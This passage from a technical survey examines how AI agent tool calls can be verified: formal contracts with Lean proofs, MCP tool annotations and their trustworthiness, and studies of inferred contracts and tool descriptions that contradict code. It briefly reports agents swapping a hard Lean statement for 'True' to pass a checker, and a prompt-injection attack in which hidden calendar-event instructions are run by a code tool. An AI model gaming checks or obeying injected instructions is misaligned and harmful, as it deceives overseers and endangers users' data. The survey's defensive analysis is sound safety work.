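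Ciliberto and colleagues also want the parties to agree in advance on what to do if a condition fails. The Airlock might compare the payment orders with the provider's statements and refund any excess from a reserve. A deposit or insurance could cover other losses. But an automatic refund is also a tool call, so it needs its own coverage, fidelity and adequacy. Some failures don't appear in the available records, so the parties must find other evidence or accept the risk.

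A company's agreement to pay for a failure is not evidence that the failure won't happen. Compensation may be enough for an excess charge of 25 EUR, but it can't undo sending a passport to the wrong person. The paper leaves the design and testing of these arrangements to later work.

### What Lean has checked

The paper describes its Lean development in one short paragraph. The public code repository contains the formal definitions and checked proofs, links them to the paper's results, makes their assumptions explicit, and documents the implementation.

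A machine-checked proof shows that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. It can't establish that a payment provider respects its limits, because that is one of the assumptions.

Even a sound checker can accept a proof of the wrong statement. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case where agents changed the notation in a system for submitting Lean proofs. Such a change can replace a difficult statement with "True", which anyone can prove. The Airlock therefore constructs the obligation itself from the agreed definitions, and it must run exactly the tool and input that appear in the obligation.

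Ciliberto and colleagues report no deployment or experiment. The travel agent session is an illustration with schematic proofs. They say that an evaluation should measure whether contracts capture what people want, whether agents find proofs in time, and what the whole system costs compared with other safeguards. It should also count completed tasks and rejected calls, because a system that rejects every call never breaks a contract.

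### The cost of contracts, models and proofs

No one has yet measured how much work it takes to write a contract and its tool models, but the paper describes why this is hard. A travel contract, for example, might require a flight and a hotel without requiring their dates to match. The agent could then satisfy every clause and still book a useless trip. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that language models could draft the clauses, explain them in ordinary language and search for cases like this before anyone signs.

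A tool model has to account for changes that the tool doesn't cause. If a price can rise without limit during a call, a correct D must allow every higher price, and the agent may be unable to prove that any purchase fits the budget. A narrower D would let the agent buy, but would be false if the price jumped. The model's author therefore needs a reliable limit on price changes, which somebody else usually has to provide.

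Some clauses depend on judgement, such as whether a hotel suits a family. In PC2, the parties choose an expert in advance, such as a language model with a fixed prompt, and its verdict counts as the truth. A hotel could write its description to win a high rating, and the proof would still be valid.

The agent must find the proofs. No general procedure can decide every obligation that the logic can express, and a proof is useless if it arrives after its window has closed. The agent can delegate the work to a separate theorem prover, and modules can supply lemmas, such as a limit on how much a payment tool can charge. If the agent runs on another company's servers, that company sees whatever the agent sees, so the parties must count it as a recipient of their data.

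Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that a binding contract can harm outsiders, for example by making a threat more credible or holding a harmful agreement together. They suggest requiring extra approval for some contracts.

The proof machinery adds little for the travel budget. Once somebody has derived b + q ≤ 2000 from the contract and the tool models, an ordinary program can check it without any proof from the agent. Proofs become necessary when a clause is too complex for a program to decide, and the paper does not test such a case. The ordinary program would also need coverage, fidelity and adequacy, because its arithmetic would be correct even when a hotel charged 25 EUR too much.

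## Model Context Protocol annotations: what tool authors declare today

PC2 needs a detailed model of every tool, but most tools that agents call come with much less information. Agents access many of these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month by July 2026.

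An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the part of an AI application that calls them. For each tool, the server sends the client a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema listing the arguments and their types. The server's author can also fill in four optional yes-or-no fields, called annotations, that describe the tool's behaviour.

### Four hints and their defaults

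| Field | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | the tool does not change its environment | false |
| destructiveHint | the tool's changes may go beyond adding things | true |
| idempotentHint | repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | false |
| openWorldHint | the tool deals with outside parties, such as websites | true |

If a tool's author sets no annotations, worst-case defaults apply, and the client should assume that the tool may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and may bring in text from untrusted sources.

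As effect contracts, the defaults are the weakest possible. They allow any change, so they cannot be false or mislead anyone. A tool author who sets any other value makes a stronger promise. "Read-only" means that the call changes nothing, and "not destructive" means that it only adds.

These promises are too coarse for the backup proof. If backup(r) is truly not destructive, it cannot remove a live record or an existing copy, which is part of what the proof needs. But delete(r) is destructive, and no hint lets its author declare that it removes only record r from the live database. A tool that also wiped every copy would fit the same hints, so the proof fails at the delete case.

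The word "destructive" also has a narrower meaning in MCP than in EffectWorld. The documentation for MCP's C# library contrasts destructive updates with additive ones. Emails and payments only add something, so a tool author could reasonably mark the tools that send them as not destructive. A client that asks for confirmation only before destructive calls would then send both without asking.

### What use is a flag that nobody can trust?

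The Model Context Protocol added these hints in its March 2025 revision. A year later, *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a post on the protocol's blog, described the dispute behind them. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wrote during the review that the information would be very useful "if it could be trusted", but wondered how a client could use a flag it could not trust. A server can claim that a tool is read-only and delete the user's files anyway. Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even a tool's display title.

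As a compromise, the protocol's developers called all the fields hints and required clients to consider them untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. Each client may still choose which servers' hints to rely on. The rule is in both the November 2025 revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), and the current revision of 28 July 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026). A reference page for the C# library, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, adds that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server.

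The cautious defaults make it even harder to answer Spahr-Summers. Each default is already the most cautious value, so a hint can only justify relaxing the client's precautions, and a client should not relax them because of a hint from a server it does not trust. A client that applies the defaults strictly therefore gains no safety information from an untrusted server. A more lenient client, which runs unannotated tools without asking, can still benefit from a warning, because a false warning only causes an unnecessary prompt. According to the blog, clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

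### Hint or contract?

The hints are more useful when the client trusts the server. Clients most often use them to decide when to ask the user. A read-only tool may run without a prompt, while a destructive one triggers a warning. An organisation can also feed hints into a program that enforces its policies, such as one that blocks open-world tools after the agent has read private data. Such a program can tolerate some wrong hints if it checks them against other evidence.

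Other uses have barely begun. As of March 2026, no MCP client let users filter tools by their annotations, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. GitHub's read-only mode came closest, and about 17% of users had turned it on.

Even accurate hints can miss a danger that comes from combining tools. The blog cites an attack that uses a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's computer. The attacker hides instructions in a calendar event's description, the agent reads them, and the code tool carries them out. This can happen even if the calendar tool is read-only. The programmer Simon Willison calls the three abilities that together make data theft possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. A user who installs tools from several servers can easily give one agent all three.

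The maintainers therefore suggest asking whether any new annotation is a hint or a contract. If its usefulness depends on it being true, they regard it as a contract and would place it in the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime. For example, a database can reject deletions from a tool's account, and a sandbox can block a program's access to the network, regardless of the tool's annotations.

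In the maintainers' test, "contract" means something that a system enforces, whereas an effect contract is a statement that can be false. The test works well for limits that an operator can impose from outside, but less well for facts that only the tool's owner controls. For example, a sandbox on the client's side cannot make a remote payment service recognise a repeated request, or show whether it does. The client needs a true statement about the service, but under the test such a statement does not belong in the annotations.

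### Five proposals and a new revision

When the blog post appeared, five proposals for new annotations were open. The first, which staff at GitHub and OpenAI wrote together, concerns trust and sensitivity. According to a post of 13 March 2026 on an unofficial blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), this proposal would also attach labels to a tool's replies. A session's sensitivity could never fall, so once the agent had read something confidential, the client would treat the rest of the session as confidential.

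Another proposal covers a broad set of annotations for governance and user interfaces. Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer, objected to an early draft because he could not see how the annotations would change a client's behavior. The other three proposals would each add a single field: unsafeOutputHint, secretHint and trustedHint.

An interest group now discusses these ideas but can only make recommendations. Its founding document of April 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, lists the first two proposals as drafts and omits the three single fields from its active proposals. It also lists a draft for preflight checks, in which a client queries the server about a single call. At present, tool authors have to mark a tool that can both read and delete files as destructive for every call. With a preflight check, the server could return "read-only" when the call's arguments specify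 only reading.

None of this has reached the protocol yet. The July revision made many other changes, but Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) contains nothing about the four hints.

### What 98,291 tools declare

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, counted how often tool authors use the hints. They started from the official MCP registry, which listed 18,688 distinct servers on 27 July 2026. They excluded about half of these, which run only on the user's own computer, because probing them would have meant running their code. They requested tool lists from the other 9,234 servers. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools, and almost all the rest failed to connect.

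One publisher, Pipeworx, accounts for 45% of those tools, and every one of its tools has all four hints, so the totals are quite different without it.

| Share of tools | All servers | Without Pipeworx |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| No hints | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| destructiveHint present and applicable | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Declared destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

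The fourth row is low because destructiveHint is meaningful only for tools that are not read-only. Tool authors, or the software they use, filled it in for 65.8% of all tools, but most of those tools are also marked read-only.

The most common combination, found on 39.9% of tools, is read-only, not destructive, idempotent and open-world. This is Pipeworx's template, and without Pipeworx the share falls to 7.3%. A filled-in field is therefore weak evidence that somebody considered the particular tool. Trofimov and Novikov draw no conclusions about what tool authors intended.

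Some publishers generate the hints automatically. StackOne, a company that sells connectors to business software, labels each action "read", "write" or "delete", among other labels, and derives the hints from the label. It marks "write" actions as "not destructive", which is accurate for an action that creates a support ticket. An action that overwrites a ticket would get the same hint unless somebody corrected it by hand, which StackOne allows.

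Under the defaults, a client must treat the 26.0% of tools with no hints as destructive, in addition to the 3.1% marked destructive. That makes at least 29.1% of all tools, and at least 50.4% if Pipeworx's tools are excluded. A client that followed the rules strictly would have to warn its users about half of the tools from other publishers, and users who see that many warnings may well stop reading them.

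The census also shows only what servers declare, since Trofimov and Novikov did not call any of the tools. A payment service may recognise repeated requests even if its author left idempotentHint empty.

### A random draw of local servers

The census left out servers that people install on their own computers. In August 2026, Afsar drew 400 of these at random from 7,258 candidates in the MCP registry (*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, 2026). All 400 were packages for npm, which distributes JavaScript programs. Afsar tried to start each server once, without repairing it or supplying any passwords.

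Only 195 servers (48.8%) started and completed the opening exchange of messages. Another 53 needed credentials, two packages were unavailable, and 150 failed for other reasons, mostly because they never started.

The 195 working servers offered 2,766 tools, 58.8% of which had no annotations. On an earlier list of 24 well-known servers that Afsar had chosen by hand, the figure was 41.5%. Afsar concludes that hand-picked lists overstate how common annotations are, because reference servers tend to have them.

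That explanation is plausible, but the comparison is weak. Only 16 of the 24 hand-picked servers started, and a few of them could account for the whole difference. The random draw is also less precise than 2,766 independent observations would be, because tools on the same server were either all annotated or all unannotated. Of the 194 servers with any tools, 72 had annotations on every tool and 122 had none. One server had 300 tools, 11% of the total.

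The two studies give three figures for the share of tools without annotations: 26.0% in the census, 47.2% in the census without Pipeworx, and 58.8% in the random draw. The census covers remote servers, which companies host for others to use, while the draw covers programs that users install. One prolific publisher can dominate the census because it includes every remote server that answered, but is less likely to dominate a random draw of 400 from many publishers. None of the figures is weighted by use, so an unused tool counts as much as a heavily used one.

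### What a payment tool would have to declare

Suppose a tool called pay_invoice pays an invoice from a company's account. Its author has filled in all four hints truthfully, marking the tool as not read-only, not destructive (it only adds a payment), not idempotent, and open-world. An agent calls it to pay $900 for invoice 17, and the connection breaks before the reply arrives.

The protocol provides little help at this point. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), which sets the rules for remote connections, requires the server to treat the closed connection as a cancellation. The server should stop work as soon as it can and must not send any further message about the request. But the money may already have been sent. The client can no longer resume a broken reply, because the July revision removed that feature. To try again, it must send a new request with a new number, so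 the server cannot use the number to recognise the repeat.

Trofimov and Novikov go through what the agent can do next:

- If it pays again, it may pay twice.
- If it carries on as though the payment had worked, the supplier may never get the money.
- If it requests a refund, it may get $900 back for a payment that never happened.
- If it abandons the order and does nothing more, a payment for the abandoned order may still go through.

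Waiting avoids all four errors but leaves the task unfinished. Trofimov and Novikov argue that no client-side procedure can both finish the task and rule out these errors unless the tool offers a reliable way to establish what happened. They present this as a consequence of their definitions and leave a formal proof to later work.

They identify several things that the hints cannot express. For pay_invoice, the main ones are the following.

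**An idempotency key** is an identifier that stays the same when the client retries a payment, like the one in PC2's payment ledger. Tool authors can use `idempotentHint` to declare that repeating a call is safe, but not to specify which argument holds the key or that a retry must reuse it. If a language model made up a new key for the second attempt, the service would pay again.

An idempotency key prevents a double payment, but the agent may also need to know whether the first payment went through. The contract would name a call that looks up a payment's status by its key. An optional MCP extension called tasks partly does this by giving the client a handle for checking on a long-running call. But if the connection breaks before the handle arrives, the client doesn't know whether the call started and has no handle to check it with.

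For compensation, the contract would specify which call reverses a payment, what that call requires, and what counts as success. A refund that returns $900 but not a $25 fee only partly reverses the payment. Before returning any money, a safe refund call would check whether the original payment happened.

**Commutativity.** Two operations commute if their order makes no difference. Suppose the account holds $1,000 and two agents try to pay invoices of $700 and $600. Only the first payment to arrive can go through, so the order matters. If the account held $2,000, both would go through in either order. A label on pay_invoice alone can't express whether a payment commutes with another operation, because that depends on the other operation and on the balance. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the declaration has to be attached to the shared resource, here the account.

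**Visibility.** The supplier may see the payment and ship the goods straight away. A refund then returns the money but does not recall the shipment. The contract would specify who can see a payment before it is final, and whether the service can hold the payment until the agent completes the rest of the order.

The idempotence hint partly covers the first of these, and no hint covers the others. An author can explain them in the tool's description or build them into its arguments, but a client would then need separate handling for each tool's arrangement.

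These declarations would help an agent recover from a fault, but they would not limit how much it spends. Drawing a conclusion about the company's budget also requires a limit on how much money each call can take out of the account, as in the refund example. The four hints cannot express that limit either.

### Who vouches for the declaration?

Adding more fields would not make the declarations in them true. Trofimov and Novikov explicitly leave aside the case of a tool whose author wrongly declares it reversible. Someone has to be responsible for the declaration's accuracy, and there are three obvious candidates.

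The server's author is best placed to know what the tool does, but has a reason to understate its effects, because clients may skip the confirmation prompt for tools declared read-only. The author may also be wrong. A comparison of descriptions with code on 2,214 servers found contradictions between them.

The client can decide which servers to trust. A company that writes its own servers and runs them behind its own access controls has good reason to rely on their hints. Elsewhere, according to the Model Context Protocol blog, most clients treat installing a server as the sign of trust. In effect, the user vouches for the tools, usually without having read their code.

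A directory could review servers before listing them. A listing in the official registry is not evidence of such a review, since Afsar found that 37.5% of the servers in the random draw failed the opening exchange for reasons other than missing credentials. A program can check within seconds that all four hints are present, but not whether they are true. A reviewer can catch some false hints by calling the tool in a test account and comparing the account before and after. But a tool that lists invoices and secretly deletes expired ones would still pass if the test account had no expired invoices.

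Reading the code would catch that tool, provided that the server runs the code the reviewer read. With a local package, the user can install the exact version the reviewer approved, but a remote server's owner can change the code at any time. The Model Context Protocol specification provides a notification, for clients that ask for one, when a server's list of tools changes. If a tool starts behaving differently while its name, description and hints stay the same, the list has not changed, so the client has no reason to expect a notification. An operator who relies on the review therefore also relies on the server's owner to report such changes.

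## Contract2Tool: contracts inferred from documentation and past runs

Filling in four hints is easy, but writing a contract that can support a proof takes much more work. In *Caruca*, Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues (2025) needed 80 person-hours to record by hand which arguments 120 command-line programs accept. That is 40 minutes per program, and it doesn't include describing what the programs do. At the same rate, the 98,291 tools that Trofimov and Novikov counted would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work, and many would change in the meantime.

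*Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) instead has a language model write the contracts. A filter from *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) then uses them to hide every tool the agent doesn't need for its next step.

### From evidence to contract

The language model receives evidence about one tool at a time. This can include the tool's name and description, its input and output schemas, short documentation, and execution traces. A trace records the information the agent had before a call, the call and its result, and the information the agent had afterwards.

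The model then fills in what the tool requires, what it produces, its risk (low, medium or high) and, optionally, its cost. The first two fields list pieces of information, such as event_id, the identifier of a calendar event. Since the model may write "event identifier" instead, the next step translates its wording into a fixed vocabulary, removes duplicates and rejects anything outside that vocabulary.

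Suppose a user asks an agent to move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 PM. The agent knows the date, the description and the new time, but the tool update_event also needs an event_id, which search_events can supply.

Several models inferred from documentation alone that search_events produces a list of events. That description is reasonable for a human reader, but the filter matches exact names, so it can't match the search to update_event, which needs event_id. A trace shows that event_id is missing before the search and present after it, so the model can list event_id under "produces". For update_event, the model lists event_id under "requires" and event_updated under "produces", and marks the risk as high because the tool changes the calendar.

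The filter looks for the shortest sequence of tools that leads from the information the agent has to the goal, and shows the agent only the first tool. Here it shows search_events, then update_event. It never shows delete_event, although that tool also concerns the calendar.

### Results on a hundred invented tools

Babu and Iyer tested their method on 100 invented tools with simulated replies. The reference answers, called gold contracts, come from the benchmark's design, not from the behaviour of real tools.

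The scores for preconditions and effects are F1 scores. Precision is the share of the predicted items that are correct, recall is the share of the correct items that the model predicted, and F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). These are the averages over several language models:

| Evidence | Preconditions (F1) | Effects (F1) | Correct risk labels | Exact contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
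| Name | 0.77 | 0.86 | 63% | 43% |
| Name and description | 0.72 | 0.86 | 67% | 44% |
| The same plus schema | 0.99 | 0.80 | 67% | 54% |
| The same plus documentation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 67% | 51% |

The schema almost determines the preconditions, because in this benchmark a precondition is a piece of information the tool takes as input. The scores for effects fell as the models read more, probably because of misleading descriptions like the one for the calendar search. With both documentation and traces, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.98 for effects, and 77% of its contracts matched the reference exactly.

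A third of the risk labels were wrong even with documentation, and the automatic validation checks only the form of a contract. Babu and Iyer point out that risk depends on the user's intentions and the organisation's rules, and they recommend that people review the contracts of high-risk tools.

The next test was whether the filter showed the right tool at each of 283 steps. With the contracts Opus 4.8 wrote from documentation, it showed the right tool at 238 steps, a wrong one at 23 and none at 22. With contracts based on traces, it showed the right tool at all 283 steps.

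Finally, four language models attempted 102 tasks each. They completed 77.5% of the tasks when given all 100 tools, 99.0% with the filter and the gold contracts, and 98.0% with the filter and the inferred contracts. The last two figures differ by four runs out of 408, all with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The filter also cut the average amount of text processed per task by about 90%.

These results show that inferred contracts can work well for choosing tools, but the traces made the contracts easy to infer. After each successful call, the simulated environment adds the tool's gold effects to the agent's knowledge, so the difference between "before" and "after" in a trace contains those effects.

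Most of the traces also come from successful runs of the benchmark's own tasks, and none of the task types Babu and Iyer list involves deleting anything. The benchmark includes tools such as delete_file only as distractions, so those runs provide no evidence about the tools whose effects matter most.

### Nine effects out of ten

Good average accuracy is enough for choosing tools, since an error usually makes only one task fail. But a safety proof has to cover every call, so a single omission can invalidate it.

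Suppose the deletion tool from the backup example makes ten changes when it deletes record r, and an inferred contract also lists ten:

| Change | Does the tool make it? | Is it in the contract? |
|---|---|---|
| Removes r from the live database | yes | yes |
| Eight minor changes, such as a new line in the activity log | yes | yes |
| Removes the copy of r on the same disk | yes | no |
| Removes the customer from the mailing list | no | yes |

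Precision and recall are both 9/10, so F1 is 0.9. The invented change makes the contract less useful to the operator, because nobody can prove that the customer stays on the mailing list. The missed change lets the operator seemingly prove that no record is lost, and the agent then destroys the only copy of invoice 17.

F1 weights the two errors equally. It would also be 0.9 if the contract had missed the line in the activity log instead, though that omission would not affect the backup proof. A contract that listed all ten real changes and ten invented ones would be safe for this proof, unlike the one that scored 0.9, but it would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of only 0.67.

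Contract2Tool's own format cannot express the missing line. If s is the set of things the agent knows and E is the set of things a tool produces, the state after a call is

s ∪ E

This set can only grow because, in STRIPS terms, the contract has an add list but no delete list. Even a gold contract therefore cannot record that a copy has disappeared. "Produces" lists what a call achieves, so the dangerous error is listing something the call does not achieve.

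The fixed vocabulary can hide effects too. Suppose update_event also emails everyone invited to the appointment. If the vocabulary has no term for this, the validation step rejects the model's correct prediction. The remaining contract can still match the gold contract exactly, because both use the same vocabulary.

### What past runs can establish

In *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, Stern and Juba (2017) worked out what a planner with no description of its actions can learn from successful runs. They assumed that each run records the complete state before and after every action.

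A fact can be a precondition only if it was true before every observed call. If a fact became true during some call, it is certainly an effect. Other facts that were true after every call might also be effects, because the action may have set something to the value it already had. In symbols,

facts that some call made true ⊆ true effects ⊆ facts true after every call

Stern and Juba build a cautious model from these limits. Its precondition contains every fact that was true before every observed call, and its effects include only those that were observed. They prove that any plan based on this model works in reality, though the planner may reject other plans that would work.

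The deletion tool shows how much the proof depends on its assumptions. Suppose the runs record whether invoice 17 is live and where its copy is. The copy survives the deletion only if it is on a different disk from the invoice.

| Copy in the observed runs | Learned precondition | Prediction if the copy is on the same disk |
|---|---|---|
| always on another disk | invoice live, copy on another disk | none, since the model forbids the call |
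| sometimes on another disk, sometimes nonexistent | invoice live | the copy survives |

The first model is safe, but the second makes a false prediction even though it is based on more varied evidence. Stern and Juba assume that an action has the same effects in every state. Under that assumption, an action that leaves a variable unchanged at two different values never changes it. This tool violates the assumption because its effect depends on where the copy is. Later work, such as *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024), covers such actions.

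If the runs do not record where the copies are, no method can learn the effect from them. Even with complete records, as Stern and Juba note, no finite number of runs guarantees the exact model, because a tool may never run in the situation that matters.

They do calculate how many runs are enough to make the cautious model useful. With |A| actions and |X| variables that each take at most d values, it is enough to observe

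m ≥ (2 ln d · |A| / ε) × (|X| + log₂(2|A| / δ))

runs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the planner then fails to find a plan for at most a fraction ε of new problems of the same kind. For 20 actions, 50 yes-or-no variables and ε = δ = 0.05, this gives about 33,000 runs. Few operators have that many recorded runs with complete states, and the guarantee would not cover problems of a new kind.

### Running the tool in a sandbox

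Caruca runs a command in many situations and records what happens, rather than relying on past runs. It uses a language model only to extract the command's options and argument types from the manual. An ordinary program then combines up to four options with different arguments and file systems, in which a path may lead to a file, a directory or nothing. For rm, the Unix command that deletes files, this gives 8,749,056 combinations.

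Each combination runs in a sandbox that keeps its changes away from the real files. Caruca records the command's requests to the operating system and compares the files before and after. The state before the run becomes the precondition, and the changes become the postcondition. For example, rm with no options removes a file, but if the path points to a directory, it removes nothing and reports an error.

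The effects in such a contract are observed, but the command may behave differently in situations nobody tried. Lamprou and colleagues give the example of a version of rm that writes an extra file whenever it deletes exactly five files. Caruca would miss the extra file if it never tried deleting five. It also doesn't vary environment variables, which can change what a command does. By default it records only requests that concern files, so a contract would omit a secret upload.

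Lamprou and colleagues compared Caruca's results with handwritten specifications for 60 commands. Caruca was correct for 59 and failed on git because Caruca's test file systems contained no git repositories. Some of the handwritten specifications were wrong. One treated grep, which searches text, as always able to process a file in separate pieces, but this fails when grep counts matches, because each piece produces its own count.

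Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) applied a similar method in *CAREFUL-Bench* to 128 functions from an agent benchmark. They classified a function as "write" if any successful call changed the state of the simulated service, and as "read" otherwise. They counted a write as idempotent if repeating it changed nothing in any test, which they call evidence and not proof. One function failed in all 82 calls, so they classified it as "read". This was harmless because the benchmark's designers had built the function to fail, but a real tool that failed 82 times for lack of a password might delete something once it had one.

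Running a function does not show whether a change is destructive, so two people and two language models judged the 49 writes separately. They disagreed on 11. Kovalenko and Redchych cautiously labelled a write destructive if any of the four judged it so.

A general contract is of little use for some commands. The Unix command xargs runs whatever command its arguments name, and a build command follows instructions in a file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes 11 tasks in which a routine command destroys files, though nothing in its name or arguments suggests it will. None of four widely used coding agents reliably prevented the damage. The paper proposes a file system that shows the agent every changed file after each command and lets it return to an earlier snapshot. The agent can then see what the command did to its files instead of relying on a prediction, but it can't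 use a snapshot to undo effects outside the file system, such as a sent email.

### Letting a language model imagine the effect

*Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent rehearse its plan with simulated tools before it calls the real ones. A language model reads the tool's description, invents a plausible reply and updates a short text that describes the state. For example, if the agent removes an apple from the cart, the model changes "apples in cart: 3" to "apples in cart: 2".

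Another step checks whether the plan has achieved the user's goal. If not, the agent tries again, up to three times in the main tests. With these rehearsals, GPT-4o's score on a tool-calling benchmark rose from 76.9% to 84.6%.

In a fully simulated rehearsal, only the tool's description and the agent's calls are observed; the tool's reply and the change of state are guesses. The agent, the simulator and the judge also use the same language model in these tests, so they may all make the same mistake about a tool. If a deletion tool's description doesn't mention that it wipes copies on the same disk, those copies will probably survive in the simulation.

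Zhang and colleagues tested whether the judge could recognise good plans, but did not directly compare the imagined states with real ones. The judge recognised 96.7% of successful plans with real tools and 91.3% with simulated ones, and it caught 87.5% of failed plans in both cases.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) directly compared how well language models predict a tool's reply and the resulting state in other simulated environments. It gave seven models the exact state before a call and the tool's code, and asked for the reply and the new state. When nothing changed, the models almost always got the state right. When one or two things changed, DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted the reply correctly in 80% of cases but the state in only 22%. With seven to twelve changes, it got the state right in 4%. Scoring required an exact match, and some values, such as the time of a call, may have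 been impossible to predict. Even so, a convincing reply was poor evidence of a correct state.

Zhang and colleagues warn against treating Gecko as a faithful substitute for real tools, especially when a tool depends on a hidden database. For airline and shop tasks, they therefore ran the real read-only tools and simulated only the tools that change something. The rehearsal is harmless as long as the tools labeled read-only change nothing.

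## Tool descriptions that contradict the code: a study of 2,214 servers

Whether a tool described as read-only changes anything depends on its code, which an agent normally cannot see. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions of thousands of public tools with their code and found that about one description in nine contradicted the code. The study counted a tool's name and arguments as part of its description, because the language model reads all of these when it chooses a tool. It did not examine MCP's four hints.

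### How the study found contradictions

Shi and colleagues started with an earlier collection of servers from several MCP marketplaces. They used only Python servers, which make up nearly 40% of the working servers. A program called DCIChecker extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 of these Python servers.

Of these tools, 2,170 (11.30%) had no description, possibly by accident. If an author doesn't supply a description, MCP's Python kit uses the comment at the top of the function. Some authors may not know this, and if they also leave out the comment, the tool has no description.

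For each of the other 17,030 tools, DCIChecker collected the main function and the project functions it calls, down to three levels. It also listed calls to sensitive operations, such as opening a network connection or deleting a file. It did not follow calls into outside libraries, so it can miss effects that happen deep inside them.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compared each description with the code under two different prompts, one to check whether they were consistent and the other to check whether they were inconsistent. In a test on 400 tools, the first prompt alone caught 47% of the real contradictions. The second caught all of them, but 21% of its alarms were false. When the two answers differed, the model weighed the reasons for each under a third prompt. The combined method caught 97% of the contradictions, and 4% of its alarms were false.

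### How common the contradictions are

DCIChecker flagged 1,907 tools, which is 9.93% of all tools and 11.20% of those with descriptions. Of the 2,214 servers, 775 (35.00%) had at least one flagged tool. The 183 servers with three or more flagged tools account for 60% of all flagged tools.

Shi and colleagues drew the 400 test cases at random from these results, 200 from the flagged tools and 200 from those that had passed. Two team members judged each case separately, and a senior researcher settled disagreements. Eight of the flagged tools were in fact consistent, and five of the tools that had passed were inconsistent.

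The 97% applies only to this sample, in which half the tools were flagged. In the full collection, tools that passed outnumber flagged ones by about eight to one, so missed contradictions matter more. Scaling up the two error rates gives:

- correctly flagged: 1,907 × 192/200 ≈ 1,831
- missed: 15,123 × 5/200 ≈ 378

That makes about 13% of the 17,030 descriptions contradictory, or 2,209, and DCIChecker found 83% of those. This estimate extrapolates from only five misses, so the true share of contradictory descriptions could plausibly be between 11% and 16%.

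### Which claims the contradictions break

In the study's definition, a tool is inconsistent if at least one of these is true:

- its claimed functions differ from its actual functions
- its actual side effects are not all among its declared side effects

The second condition is a failure of what Ciliberto and colleagues call coverage. A description counts as inconsistent if it claims a function that doesn't exist, but not if it declares a side effect that never happens.

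Shi and colleagues divide the contradictions into seven types. The examples are from real servers, and the last column gives the kind of claim each type mainly threatens.

| Type | Example | Claim at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed function missing | An order tool for a trading exchange promises to ask the user first, but submits the order at once | the task was done |
| Different function | A tool for local weather forecasts looks up exchange rates | both |
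| Undeclared function | A tool that should only echo a message adds a secret key to it | nothing bad happened |
| Vague description | "Process some data" describes a tool that puts two values into a fixed sentence | neither |
| Undeclared change | A tool that saves code to a file also changes the file's permissions | nothing bad happened |
| Undeclared transfer of data | A "local" PDF converter uploads the PDF to an outside service | nothing bad happened |
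| Undeclared use of resources | A tool that returns a document's text also leaves a file on the disk each time | nothing bad happened |

As in the backup example, an undeclared effect invalidates a safety claim, and a missing function a claim that the task was done. A vague description, like MCP's worst-case defaults, guarantees too little to support either claim.

The exchange tool is an exception because the function it lacks is a safeguard. If an operator relied on it to ask for confirmation, the operator's safety claim would be false. Another server is described as running database queries "safely", but its code runs any command it receives and makes the changes permanent.

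The most common type is the missing function, with 35.40% of all cases. The three types of undeclared side effect account for 24.8%, or about 473 tools. This is a minimum for cases with an undeclared effect, because the totals count each tool only under its main type. Of the eight examples that Shi and colleagues print, five have both a mismatched function and an undeclared side effect. The data do not show how many of the undeclared effects are dangerous. Some, such as leftover files, would not matter to most safety claims.

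A tool that passed could also invalidate a proof. Few descriptions claim to be complete, so somebody has to decide which omissions matter. The third prompt includes an instruction to disregard trivial discrepancies, but an effect that seems trivial in general may be the one an operator's proof rules out.

### Testing a contract by reading the code

Static analysis examines code without running it. The simplest kind searches for suspicious words and patterns. Shi and colleagues tested DCIChecker and two widely used security scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, on 280 contradictions they had constructed. DCIChecker flagged 263, Bandit 58 and Semgrep 12. Semgrep and Bandit look for dangerous code, but code can contradict its description without being dangerous in itself.

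DCIChecker still relies on a language model's judgment, but showing that an effect can never happen requires an analysis that accounts for every possible run. *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models* (Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds, 2026) presents such an analysis for one kind of contract, the summaries of library functions used in taint analysis. Taint analysis traces where data can go in a program, for example whether a password can end up in a log. To save time, it often relies on these summaries, which list the inputs whose data can reach each output. Programmers write many of them by hand, and existing tools don't check them.

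Extra flows in a summary cause false alarms, but the summary is sound as long as it covers every actual flow:

actual flows ⊆ listed flows

The check has four steps:

1. Start with the worst case, in which data from every input reaches every output.
2. Remove the flows that the summary lists. The remaining flows must be impossible if the summary is sound.
3. Try to rule out each remaining flow with quick checks. For example, no data can flow into memory that the function never changes.
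4. If any flow is left, work out what must be true of the functions called inside this one, and check them in the same way.

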